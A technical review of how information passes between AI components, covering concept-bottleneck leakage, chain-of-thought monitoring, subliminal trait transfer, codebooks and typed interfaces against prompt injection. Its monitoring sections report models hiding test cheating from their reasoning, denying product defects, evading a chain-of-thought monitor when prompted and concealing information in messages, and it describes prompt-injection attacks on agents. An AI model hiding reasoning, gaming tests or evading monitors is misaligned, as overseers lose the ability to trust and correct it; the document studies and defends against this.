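CUB, the most common test dataset, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with annotations for traits such as wing colour and beak shape. For one photograph, the encoder might return scores of 0.96 for "black wings" and 0.08 for "hooked beak". The label predictor, often a weighted sum, turns these scores into a species. The encoder is the sender, the label predictor is the receiver, and the scores are the message.

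Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, set out three ways to train the two parts. In *independent training* neither part ever sees the other's output. The encoder learns to predict the true concepts $c$, and the label predictor learns to predict the label $y$ from the true concepts:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \mathcal{L}_c(g(x), c), \qquad f^* = \arg\min_f \mathcal{L}_y(f(c), y)$$

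$\mathcal{L}_c$ and $\mathcal{L}_y$ are the penalties for wrong concepts and wrong labels. *Sequential training* fits the encoder in the same way but then trains the label predictor on the encoder's actual scores, $g^*(x)$. *Joint training* fits both parts at once:

$$\min_{g,f}\; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(g(x), c) + \mathcal{L}_y(f(g(x)), y)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concept names influence training. At $\lambda = 0$ they have no influence, and the result is an ordinary end-to-end model. A bridge trained only on the final objective, through a frozen receiver, corresponds to $\lambda = 0$ with $f$ held fixed.

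Models also differ in what they pass to the label predictor. A *hard* model passes each score rounded to 0 or 1, a *soft* model passes the probability itself, and a *logit* model passes the unbounded number from which the probability is calculated.

The names are useful because they let people correct individual scores. Someone who notices that the score for "black wings" is wrong can overwrite it and run the label predictor again, which may change the predicted species. This is called an *intervention*. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a radiologist who tells a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. If the scores are logits, there is no obvious value to write in, because the logit of a probability of 1 is infinite. Engineers usually use the 95th percentile of the values that the unit produces.

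### A score that means two things

Suppose a model classifies photographs of swans, crows and ravens using a single concept, "black wings". The encoder scores swans 0.03, crows 0.91 and ravens 0.97. A person reading these scores would correctly conclude that crows and ravens have black wings and swans do not. But the label predictor can use a threshold of 0.94 to tell crows from ravens, although the concept does not distinguish them.

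The true concept gives 1 bit of information about the species, while the score gives 1.5 bits, which is enough to identify the species. For a black-winged bird, the score's decimals give one extra bit. They also make the intervention fail, because when a reviewer confirms that a crow has black wings by setting its score to 1.00, the predicted species changes from crow to raven.

Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's representation of it and $Y$ the label. In the definitions that Espinosa Zarlenga gives, *task leakage* occurs when

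$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

and *inter-concept leakage* occurs when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

The example shows task leakage, with 1.5 bits on the left-hand side of the inequality and 1 bit on the right. Inter-concept leakage would occur if the "black wings" score also rose slightly for birds with hooked beaks. Real traits are correlated, so a score may legitimately carry information about other concepts, and the right-hand side allows for that.

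Parisini and colleagues found that a small $\lambda$ increases leakage, although raising $\lambda$ never eliminated it in soft and logit models. Leakage also grows when the scores can express more than the yes-or-no annotations, when the label predictor is too simple for the task, and when the concept list lacks something the task needs. Deleting concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they tried.

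The evidence most relevant to latent messages comes from *concept embedding models*, which represent each concept with a vector instead of one number. Parisini and colleagues found that the accuracy of these models rose with the amount of information their vectors held about the label, but did not track how well the models predicted the concepts. They also cite the 2022 paper by Espinosa Zarlenga and others that introduced these models, which found that training on CUB with up to 90% of the concepts removed left accuracy essentially unchanged. Most of the information the vectors passed on therefore did not depend on the concept names.

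### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define the quantity to estimate as the information that the scores give about the label once the true concepts are known:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Each $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the label. One classifier learns to predict the label from the true concepts, and another from the true concepts and the scores together. Each classifier's average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label, estimates the corresponding $H$. The difference between the two averages is the estimated leakage.

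They tested this on artificial data with 30 controlled levels of leakage and 500 to 10,000 examples. The estimates mostly rose and fell with the true leakage, but their size depended on the type of classifier, the noise and the amount of data. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information. Estimates from random forests often barely changed with leakage, while XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the steadiest estimates.

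Part of this instability comes from subtracting one imperfect estimate from another. A poorly fitted classifier makes its own $H$ too large. This exaggerates leakage if it happens to the first classifier but can hide leakage if it happens to the second, so an auditor who finds none may have used too weak a second classifier.

Parisini and colleagues avoid training classifiers and compare the two sides of the definition directly, one concept at a time:

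$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Concepts-task leakage (CTL) has a companion measure, ICL, for pairs of concepts. Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with the accuracy that models lost under intervention ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. But CTL would miss a bit that a sender split between two scores so that neither revealed anything alone. Makonnen and colleagues' measure takes all the scores together and could in principle detect it.

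Accuracy alone does not show whether a bottleneck leaks information. Parisini and colleagues describe two models with concept accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5% and task accuracies of 99.0% and 99.1%. When they replaced every predicted concept score with the true concept, one model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, and the other fell 30 percentage points short.

A low leakage score can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), energy-based concept models had almost no leakage, with a CTL of 0.0017 compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, because they predict the label from the image and not from the concepts. A leakage test on the concepts cannot detect this bypass.

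Another way to check for leakage is to retrain the model with uninformative concept annotations. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the annotations among the training images before retraining, so that they no longer carry information about the image or its label. If the retrained model still predicts the label well, the information must be reaching the label predictor in some other form.

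### Why the names do not make a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage is the expected result of how these models are trained. The concept loss rewards a unit $z_j$ for containing everything about concept $c_j$ but does not penalise it for containing anything else. The unit could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss, as long as $c_j$ were recoverable from it.

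One experiment tested whether a concept model's units carry information beyond their labelled concepts. It used MPI3D, a dataset in which every factor behind an image is known, and left some of those factors off the concept list. The task was to identify an object's shape. One omitted factor, a horizontal-axis setting, helped with the task, and another, a vertical-axis setting, did not. Beyond what the concepts explained, the ordinary concept model's units removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about the horizontal factor and 7.4% of the uncertainty about the vertical one. For a network trained without concepts, the figures were 35.0% and 11.3%. Concept labels therefore reduced the extra information only modestly, and the units still carried some that was useless for the task.

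Their remedy adds a penalty on $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information a unit holds about the input once the concept is known. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to pulling the unit toward $+3$ when the concept is present and toward $-3$ when it is absent, and adding noise of variance 1. In the bird example, crows and ravens would both end up near $+3$, and the noise would blur the remaining difference.

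At its strongest setting, the penalty cut leakage on MPI3D to 0.0% for both factors. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, which shows that little of the original accuracy came from the named concepts. The penalty did much less on real photographs. On CUB, leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4% and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. The method has therefore eliminated leakage only in simple, artificial scenes.

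### Hard, soft and penalised models compared

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, compared hard and soft models with and without a different penalty, on $I(X;C)$, the total information that the concept layer holds about the input. These are their results on CUB for one of two versions of the penalty:

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy | Impurity score (lower is better) |
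|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, independent | 64.4% | 95.6% | 3.77 |
| Hard, independent, with penalty | 69.1% | 95.2% | 3.69 |
| Hard, joint | 65.0% | 95.6% | 4.31 |
| Hard, joint, with penalty | 65.5% | 95.1% | 2.56 |
| Soft, joint | 70.8% | 95.6% | 4.69 |
| Soft, joint, with penalty | 72.6% | 95.8% | 2.00 |
| No concepts | 91.9% | | |

The models also responded differently to intervention, in which groups of concepts were corrected in random order. The soft joint model's accuracy dipped partway through. Hard models started low and improved slowly over the first few groups. Penalised models improved steadily. Averaged over all the corrections, accuracy was 54.4% for the soft joint model and 64.6% for its penalised version. Both averages are below the uncorrected accuracies in the table, which is hard to reconcile with steady improvement, so the difference between the versions is more informative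 than the levels. When 64 concepts were replaced with random ones, the penalised model did slightly worse than the ordinary one (29.3% against 32.1%), as expected if it relied more on the concepts.

The leakage column is less convincing. It reports the Oracle Impurity Score, which measures how well a model's prediction for one concept predicts the true values of the others. Parisini and colleagues found that this score is noisy and stays well above zero for hard, independently trained models, which by their definition cannot leak. The same problem appears in the table, where the hard independent model scores 3.77, well above the penalised soft model's 2.00. The score also does not measure task leakage, which is usually the larger kind.

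Another reason for doubt is that the objective Galliamov and colleagues use penalises concepts for holding information about the input but also rewards them for predicting the label, so information that helps with the task can stay. They also report that ordinary concept models sometimes compressed the input more than the penalised ones did. Only the penalty from Almudévar and colleagues targets information beyond the named concept, which probably explains why it lowered accuracy while the one from Galliamov and colleagues raised it.

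Rounding also makes leakage easier to audit. A hard score that always equals the true concept cannot leak, because it has no decimals to carry anything else. A hard model can leak only through wrong concept values, which anyone with the true values can spot. At 95.6% accuracy, though, about five in every 112 values are wrong, and those errors could encode some extra information.

Leakage to the receiver also depends on where the rounding happens. Almudévar and colleagues tested a model that rounds after its internal representation. The representation still leaked on MPI3D, at 28.2%, but the label predictor could not use the extra information and scored only 24.2%. A monitor should therefore examine what the receiver gets after any rounding, not the sender's internal values.

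### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are incomplete, meaning that the input says something about the label that the concepts do not:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$$

A faithful report of the concepts cannot supply this missing information, so a developer has to either accept poor accuracy or let the information through in some other way.

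On this view, leakage is *benign* if the model's representation splits into a part that follows the named concept and a residual $R$, and two conditions hold. *Sufficiency* requires the residual to contain the information about the label that the concepts lack, $I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$. *Localisation* requires a named concept's information about the label to be in the part that an intervention changes. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, the error in the predicted label after every concept is set to its true value.

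The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. A non-leaky, independently trained model identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A *hybrid* model, which had 500 extra unlabelled numbers alongside the 22 concepts, identified 73.3%. It predicted the concepts about as well as the non-leaky model and responded better to intervention. For a typical species, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs were the same as in the non-leaky model. Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, the overlap was 2.0, and some leaky models stopped responding to intervention altogether.

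This refutes the claim that leakage always ruins intervention. However, the result applies only when all the concepts are corrected, because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ covers only that case. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, examines the more realistic case in which a person corrects only a few. It proves that sufficiency and localisation are not enough to prevent harm. In its construction, localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet correcting a concept can increase the expected error without limit.

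The problem arises from changing one part of the message but not the rest. Suppose the residual contains a flag for photographs in which the "black wings" score is wrong, and the label predictor has learned to reverse the score whenever the flag is present. The reversal cancels the error, so the label is right. When a reviewer corrects the score, the flag stays in place, so the label predictor reverses a correct value.

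In their CUB experiment, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its uncorrected level at least once. They then added a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the label prediction worse. This cut the share of such orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed near 78%. Corrections tended to do more harm when the concept list was less complete.

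These percentages count every increase, however tiny, and the typical harm was small. For someone who wants to know a bird's species, a well-trained leaky model is still the better choice. But the figures are averages over many photographs, so a correction can still have done harm in individual cases at a stage that counts as safe.

An overseer needs to know whether anything crossed the channel outside the named concepts. The hybrid model does badly by that standard, because its 26-point advantage over the non-leaky model depends on 500 unnamed numbers. The overlap in the five largest weights offers little reassurance, since hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a non-leaky model explains its predictions only in part. An incomplete list does only partly explain the bird's species, but in a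 strict hard model the concept values fully determine the model's answer. If that answer is wrong, the overseer can see which values produced it.

An overseer also needs interventions to work one at a time, and to work even when someone may have arranged the message to mislead. Verghese and colleagues show that the first requirement can so far be met only approximately. Neither paper tests the second, because none of their encoders had an incentive to conceal information.

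The argument for benign leakage does support adding a separate unlabelled channel, which would help an overseer. If a task needs information that the concepts lack, training tends to push that information into the named scores, where it misleads anyone who reads them. A separate channel at least puts it in a known place, where an engineer can measure it, limit it, or set it to zero and see which answers change. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists such side channels among the remedies for leakage. They work only if the named scores stop carrying the extra information, which requires a penalty like the one from Almudévar and colleagues, who suggest combining the two as future work.

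### From bird classifiers to bridges

The percentages above will not transfer to bridges between large models, but leakage there probably has the same causes. A list of named concepts is much less likely to be complete for open-ended language than for 200 species of bird. Latent messages consist of long vectors, the kind of encoding that leaked most in the image experiments.

*Label-free* concept models most closely resemble composed systems because they take their concepts from pretrained models instead of human annotators. A language model proposes the concepts, CLIP or a similar model scores each image against them, and a small label predictor trains on the scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* found strong leakage in a model of this type, whose label predictor extracted class information from the exact values of the scores.

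The largest attempt to build named concepts into a language model is Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained from scratch. Just before the output layer, a module splits the model's internal state $h$ into three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a sum of contributions from named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a sum from a larger set of unnamed ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The module shows exactly how much each part contributed to the next token, and an operator can turn a named concept up or down. But substituting the second equation into the first gives $\bar{h} = h$, so unless someone removes or edits a part, all the information in the original state passes through. The module therefore measures the flow of information without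 restricting it. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop the remainder during training to reduce the model's reliance on it, and they report that in larger models, more of each prediction goes through the concepts.

A unit's label can be incomplete even when its contribution to the output is measured exactly. For example, a unit labelled "sports" may also carry information about gender.

Most of the leakage measures described above need the true value of each named concept, and the bridges in composed systems do not come with these values. To get annotations for Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues built a library of over 33,000 concepts and trained another model to label more than a trillion tokens with them. Those labels apply to whole chunks of text rather than individual tokens, and any labelling errors would carry over into a leakage test that treated the labels as true.

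## Interfaces limited to words, codes or a few numbers

A message made of unrestricted numbers can carry more information than its labels describe. Designers can instead limit messages to a set that someone could in principle write out in advance: strings of words, codes from a fixed list, a date, a yes/no, or a pair of rounded measurements. An overseer can then log every message exactly and, if the set is small enough, test how the receiver responds to each possible message. The drawback is that the receiver loses any information the set cannot express.

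### Written reasoning

Text is the least restrictive of these interfaces. People can read it, search it and compare it with what the receiver did next, but a 200-token note can carry about 3,400 bits, so nobody can test every possible note.

The most studied text interface lies inside a single model. A reasoning model writes a *chain of thought*, then draws on it to compose an answer. Developers monitor this text, usually with other language models that look for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But the chain of thought is not a true bottleneck, because the model still has access to the prompt when it answers and its internal layers can do reasoning that the text omits.

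In a separate study, OpenAI found that the reasoning models it tested struggled to control their chains of thought, even when researchers told them about the monitoring. But GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 60.9% on a measure of such control, according to Forkast, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same length of reasoning. When testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read its chain of thought but not its actions caught less than 11% of the misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted by Gizmodo, adds that merely telling the model about a monitor can lead it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

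OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. Written reasoning therefore remains useful for catching a model that isn't trying to hide misbehavior, but if a model might be hiding it, a transcript that shows none is weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

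How much the text reveals also depends on training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested a way to increase it. Ordinary training shapes a chain of thought to produce good answers, which gives the model no reason to keep details that only a monitor would need. They instead reward the model for making the chain of thought $Z$ informative about the output $O$, beyond what the prompt $X$ already reveals. This quantity is the conditional mutual information $I(O;Z \mid X)$. To estimate it, they sample $n$ pairs of reasoning and output for the same prompt $x$ and give pair $i$ the reward

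$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_j)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. The fraction compares the output's probability after its own chain of thought with $m_i$, its average probability after all $n$ chains of thought. The reward is zero if the output is equally likely after every chain of thought. Training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought. It also penalises changes in which outputs follow from a given chain of thought, so that the model can't easily raise its reward by inventing a private code. Training doesn't involve a monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to evade one.

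One test used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while keeping the cheating out of its chain of thought. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating solutions before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model for writing more raised the share caught to only 3.9%. The new training also reduced cheating from 86.3% of solutions to 26.6%, so it changed the model's behaviour as well as what the model revealed. In a customer-support test, a larger model had learned to deny product defects, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials before the training and 93.1% after it.

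A third test concerned training models to reason briefly, which developers often do because every token costs money. Doing this to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, lowered its monitorability on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length.

Despite these gains, the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheats in the programming test. Much of what a monitor reads may also have little to do with the answer. Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. They found at least one such passage in 41.9% of the original GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought and in at most 45.5% after training, a difference within the margin of error. It is still unclear whether the improvements would survive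 further training or a model that tries to evade monitoring.

### Traits that travel in training data

A model that learns from another model's output can pick up a trait that the output never mentions, an effect called *subliminal learning*. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) recounts the original experiments, which showed that even number sequences could pass a trait from a teacher model to a student, provided that both had started from the same initial weights. Madl investigated which part of the student such a trait depends on and found that this determines which audits can detect it.

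In a small digit-recognition network, the trait passed through the internal weights. An auditor could predict the transfer by checking whether the student's first training step would point in the direction the teacher moved when it acquired the trait. The rank correlation between this check and the actual transfer was about 0.95.

In pretrained language models, a preference for a single named entity passed from teacher to student in a different way. Madl removed the name from the training targets, yet the student's probability of producing it rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value. The teacher had also raised the probability of words whose output vectors lie close to the name's, and the student learned the preference from those words. The advance check doesn't work here, but scanning the trained student for words with unusually high probability does. Editing the name's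 output vector can remove the preference.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims, was the hardest to detect. The student acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect even with words of agreement and correction masked out of the training targets. It passed four different audits in two model families.

A frozen receiver doesn't learn from its messages, so none of this happens while a composed system is running. It could happen if developers later trained a new bridge or a replacement component on logged messages. Madl's language-model students learned from the teacher's probabilities, which contain much more information than the chosen words, so the figures may overstate how much would transfer through a text log.

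### Codes from a learned list

*Vector quantisation* replaces free vectors with entries from a list called a *codebook*, which the system learns in training. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) traces the method to an earlier network, VQ-VAE. The codebook holds $K$ vectors $c_1, \dots, c_K$. For each message, the sender's encoder produces a vector $z$. The bridge measures the distance from $z$ to every entry and sends only the index of the nearest one:

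$$a = \arg\min_k \lVert z - c_k \rVert_2$$

The receiver looks up $c_a$ in its own copy of the codebook. Suppose the codebook has four entries, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the encoder produces (0.9, 0.2). The nearest entry is (1, 0), so the receiver gets (1, 0) without the decimals that could have carried extra information. One code conveys at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 2 in this case.

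During training, a tiny change in $z$ usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the encoder gets no gradient. The usual workaround is to apply the gradient at $c_a$ to $z$ as if the two were equal. The entries move toward the vectors assigned to them. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) makes each entry a moving average of those vectors, in which the old value keeps a weight of 0.99 at every update.

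Codebooks can also *collapse*, meaning that nearly all messages use a few entries and the rest go unused. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026), which builds a codebook for a language model's reasoning, counters this by starting from clusters found in real reasoning data and adding random noise to each vector before choosing its code. *CtD* (2026) found that starting entries that were too similar made it hard to give different concepts different codes, while entries that were too far apart went unused. Two versions of its system that differed only in their starting codebook performed very differently. How much task success a system loses by using a codebook therefore depends heavily on how well engineers train the codebook.

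When components communicate through a fixed set of codes, an overseer can count the possible messages. The agents in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication* used 16 codes, so each message could carry up to 4 bits, and messages carried 3.1 bits on average. Codes 1 to 4 mostly meant that an agent had found a target, 5 to 8 concerned avoiding obstacles, 9 to 12 were requests for coordination, and 13 to 16 were status updates. An auditor could send each code to the receiver and record its response.

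But the meanings are inferred from when agents used each code, not specified beforehand. Four codes share the label "obstacle avoidance", so the choice among them may carry up to 2 bits per message that the label doesn't capture. Sequences also quickly become too numerous to test, since five codes in a row allow more than a million combinations. Frequency statistics are more practical for long exchanges, and *Probing the Latent World* mentions a project in preparation that uses them to look for covert coordination between agents.

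### A short list of concepts

A list of concepts is easier to read than a list of codes because each entry has a description. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, developed such a list at Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Their system does not connect the working parts of a model. It reads the internal values of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and answers questions about what that model is doing. For each token, an encoder scores the internal state $a$ against 32,768 concepts, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero:

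$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The result $a'$ goes to a decoder, a second copy of Llama with a small trained adapter. The decoder also receives a question, such as whether the assistant is using a shortcut, and writes an answer. Because the encoder never receives the question, it has to pick concepts useful for many questions. After training, an automated process wrote a description of each concept based on the texts that activated it.

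Choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 conveys at most about 196 bits per token. The 16 scores also pass through, and at 16 bits each they can convey another 256 bits. Someone who reads only the descriptions could therefore miss more than half of the information the list can carry.

The overseer can trace the decoder's answers to a few concepts, although the quality of this evidence varies. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability. A concept whose description mentions legal or formal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. That description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may well be active on harmless prompts too. The evidence is better for Llama's mistakes in comparing numbers such as 9.11 and 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates and times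 in about 30% of these cases, and date-related concepts were active in over 90%. Earlier researchers had also corrected such errors by suppressing date-related neurons.

The loss of accuracy varied by task. With enough training, the decoder matched a comparison system that read all the internal values at identifying what Llama assumed about its users. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the decoder could detect that Llama was about to comply with a harmful request disguised to get past its safety training. For one kind of disguise, it succeeded 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. For another, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the success rate, so the 16 concepts had evidently left out information present in the internal values.

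### Typed fields between language models

Restricting the kind of value that may cross an interface is mainly a defence against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page. The danger is greatest when the model can also take actions. One solution is to split the work between a *quarantined* model, which reads the untrusted material but has no tools, and a *privileged* model, which has tools but never sees the material.

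*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a 2025 system in which a privileged model writes a plan based only on the user's request. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. An injected instruction can corrupt a value that the plan uses but can't add a step to the plan. However, the plan can't easily adapt to what the system discovers while carrying it out.

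In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model send integers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. Their shopping agent reduces each product review to two integers from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. Their bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug, the expected size of the fix and a list of suspicious code passages, identified by file and line numbers.

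In *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), one agent reads everything and sends text hints of at most 100 or 200 characters to a second agent, which takes the actions. The first agent can see the second agent's progress, so each hint needs to supply only what is missing for the next step. A detector screens the hints for injections.

| Task | What reaches the acting model | Tasks completed, without and with the defence | Successful attacks, without and with the defence |
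|---|---|---|---|
| Office and travel tasks (AgentDojo) | CaMeL: plan fixed in advance | 61.9% → 30.9% | 41.5% → 0% |
| Office and travel tasks (AgentDojo) | Twin Agent: 200-character hints | 61.9% → 62.9% | 41.5% → 0.1% |
| Online shopping | Two integers per review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | A list of time slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | Categories, file and line numbers | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |
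| Fixing software bugs | Twin Agent: 100-character hints | 61.2% → 62.5% | 97.0% → 0% |

The CaMeL figure is slightly unfair because Hu and colleagues gave it three attempts per task instead of the usual ten. They put its score with ten attempts at about 35%, still far from the "comparable task performance" that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* attributes to it.

Typed fields did not lower success when the task needed only a score or a time slot. Bug reports contain explanations that don't fit into categories and line numbers, and with typed fields the bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes. Short hints avoided that loss on a similar set of bugs. On the AgentDojo tasks that involve the messaging app Slack, however, they lowered success from 90.5% to 66.7%, though gains on other tasks offset this drop. Twin Agent also cost about twice as much to run as the unprotected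 bug-fixing agent.

Typed fields have a lower success rate, but they guarantee that no instruction written by an attacker reaches the privileged model. The values can still be false. Fake reviews could push a product's score up, for example, and Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as a separate problem. A type also doesn't limit capacity by itself, since a long enough integer could encode an entire document. The shopping agent avoids this because its two integers from 0 to 10 carry less than 7 bits per review.

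A 100-character hint can carry about 660 bits, and it is safe only if attackers can't fit a persuasive injection into that space. Hu and colleagues tested this by optimising malicious hints and planting text that made the first agent forward them. The second agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of 232 runs. None of the 11 attacks worked again when each was rerun five times, so their success seems to have been partly chance, but an attacker can keep trying.

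Injections can still pass through labelled fields if the fields can hold free text. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) replayed 649 injections that had all succeeded against a single agent. Requiring messages in JSON, a common format with labelled fields, left 14.18% of them successful. Separating the agents that read from the agents that act left 0.31% successful, and using both measures stopped them all.

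### Two numbers for a taxiing aircraft

The strictest interfaces carry only a few physical quantities. TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network takes an image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the line, in metres, and its heading error $\theta$, in degrees. A simple controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the rule as

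$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

An aircraft 5 metres off the line with a heading error of 10 degrees gets a steering angle of −8.1 degrees. If the network misjudges the distance by one metre, the steering angle changes by 0.74 degrees. An overseer can work out the immediate effect of any perception error without looking inside the network.

Errors also accumulate, because each steering action changes the next camera image. The aircraft's movement is easy to describe with equations, but the images are not, so Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) took the images out of the analysis in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They divided the distance into five bands and the heading into three, giving 15 possible states. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it reported each band. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead,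 for example, the network classified the heading correctly 67.5% of the time, as angled to one side 30.4% of the time and to the other side 2.1%.

These frequencies stand in for both the camera and the network. Combined with the controller and a simplified model of the aircraft's movement, they form a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The program PRISM can then calculate the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, one calculation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. The size of the Markov chain depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network, so the method would work equally well with a much larger network.

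The counts also show that the network confused the left side of the line with the right in only 8 images, but when the aircraft was angled in one direction, the network reported the opposite direction in 10.7% of cases. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard that rejects an image if the network's internal values match patterns associated with large errors. The system then takes another image, and it stops after a set number of rejections. About 82% of images passed. On those images, the heading band was correct 76% of the time, up from 70%, and the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway fell.

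The calculation is valid only if the images in operation resemble those in the test set. It also treats errors in successive images as independent, but glare would probably mislead the network many times in a row. Another approach replaces the camera with a generative network that produces an image for any position, so that software can analyse the whole loop. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that earlier work of this kind had to simplify the networks. The proofs in that earlier work therefore apply to the simplified stand-in, not to the real camera.

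This kind of analysis can show that a system is inadequate. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing wanted TaxiNet to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. In *SAVER* (2024), an aircraft that started 5 metres off the line and received noisy images had less than a 90% chance of being within 1 metre of the line after taxiing 100 metres.

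The drawback of such a narrow interface is that the controller gets no other information. With only two numbers about the centre line, it can't detect a truck parked ahead.

### Waymo's structured outputs

Driving on public roads requires far more information than two numbers. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, argues in the Understanding AI article *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that no list of variables is enough to drive well. Waymo's system therefore combines a structured interface with an unstructured one.

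Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two encoders. One merges data from cameras, lidar and radar, and the other is a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. The components exchange learned vectors, and training signals pass through the whole system. The system also produces structured outputs such as objects, their attributes and parts of the road layout. A diagram by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, includes written rationales and text tokens among these outputs.

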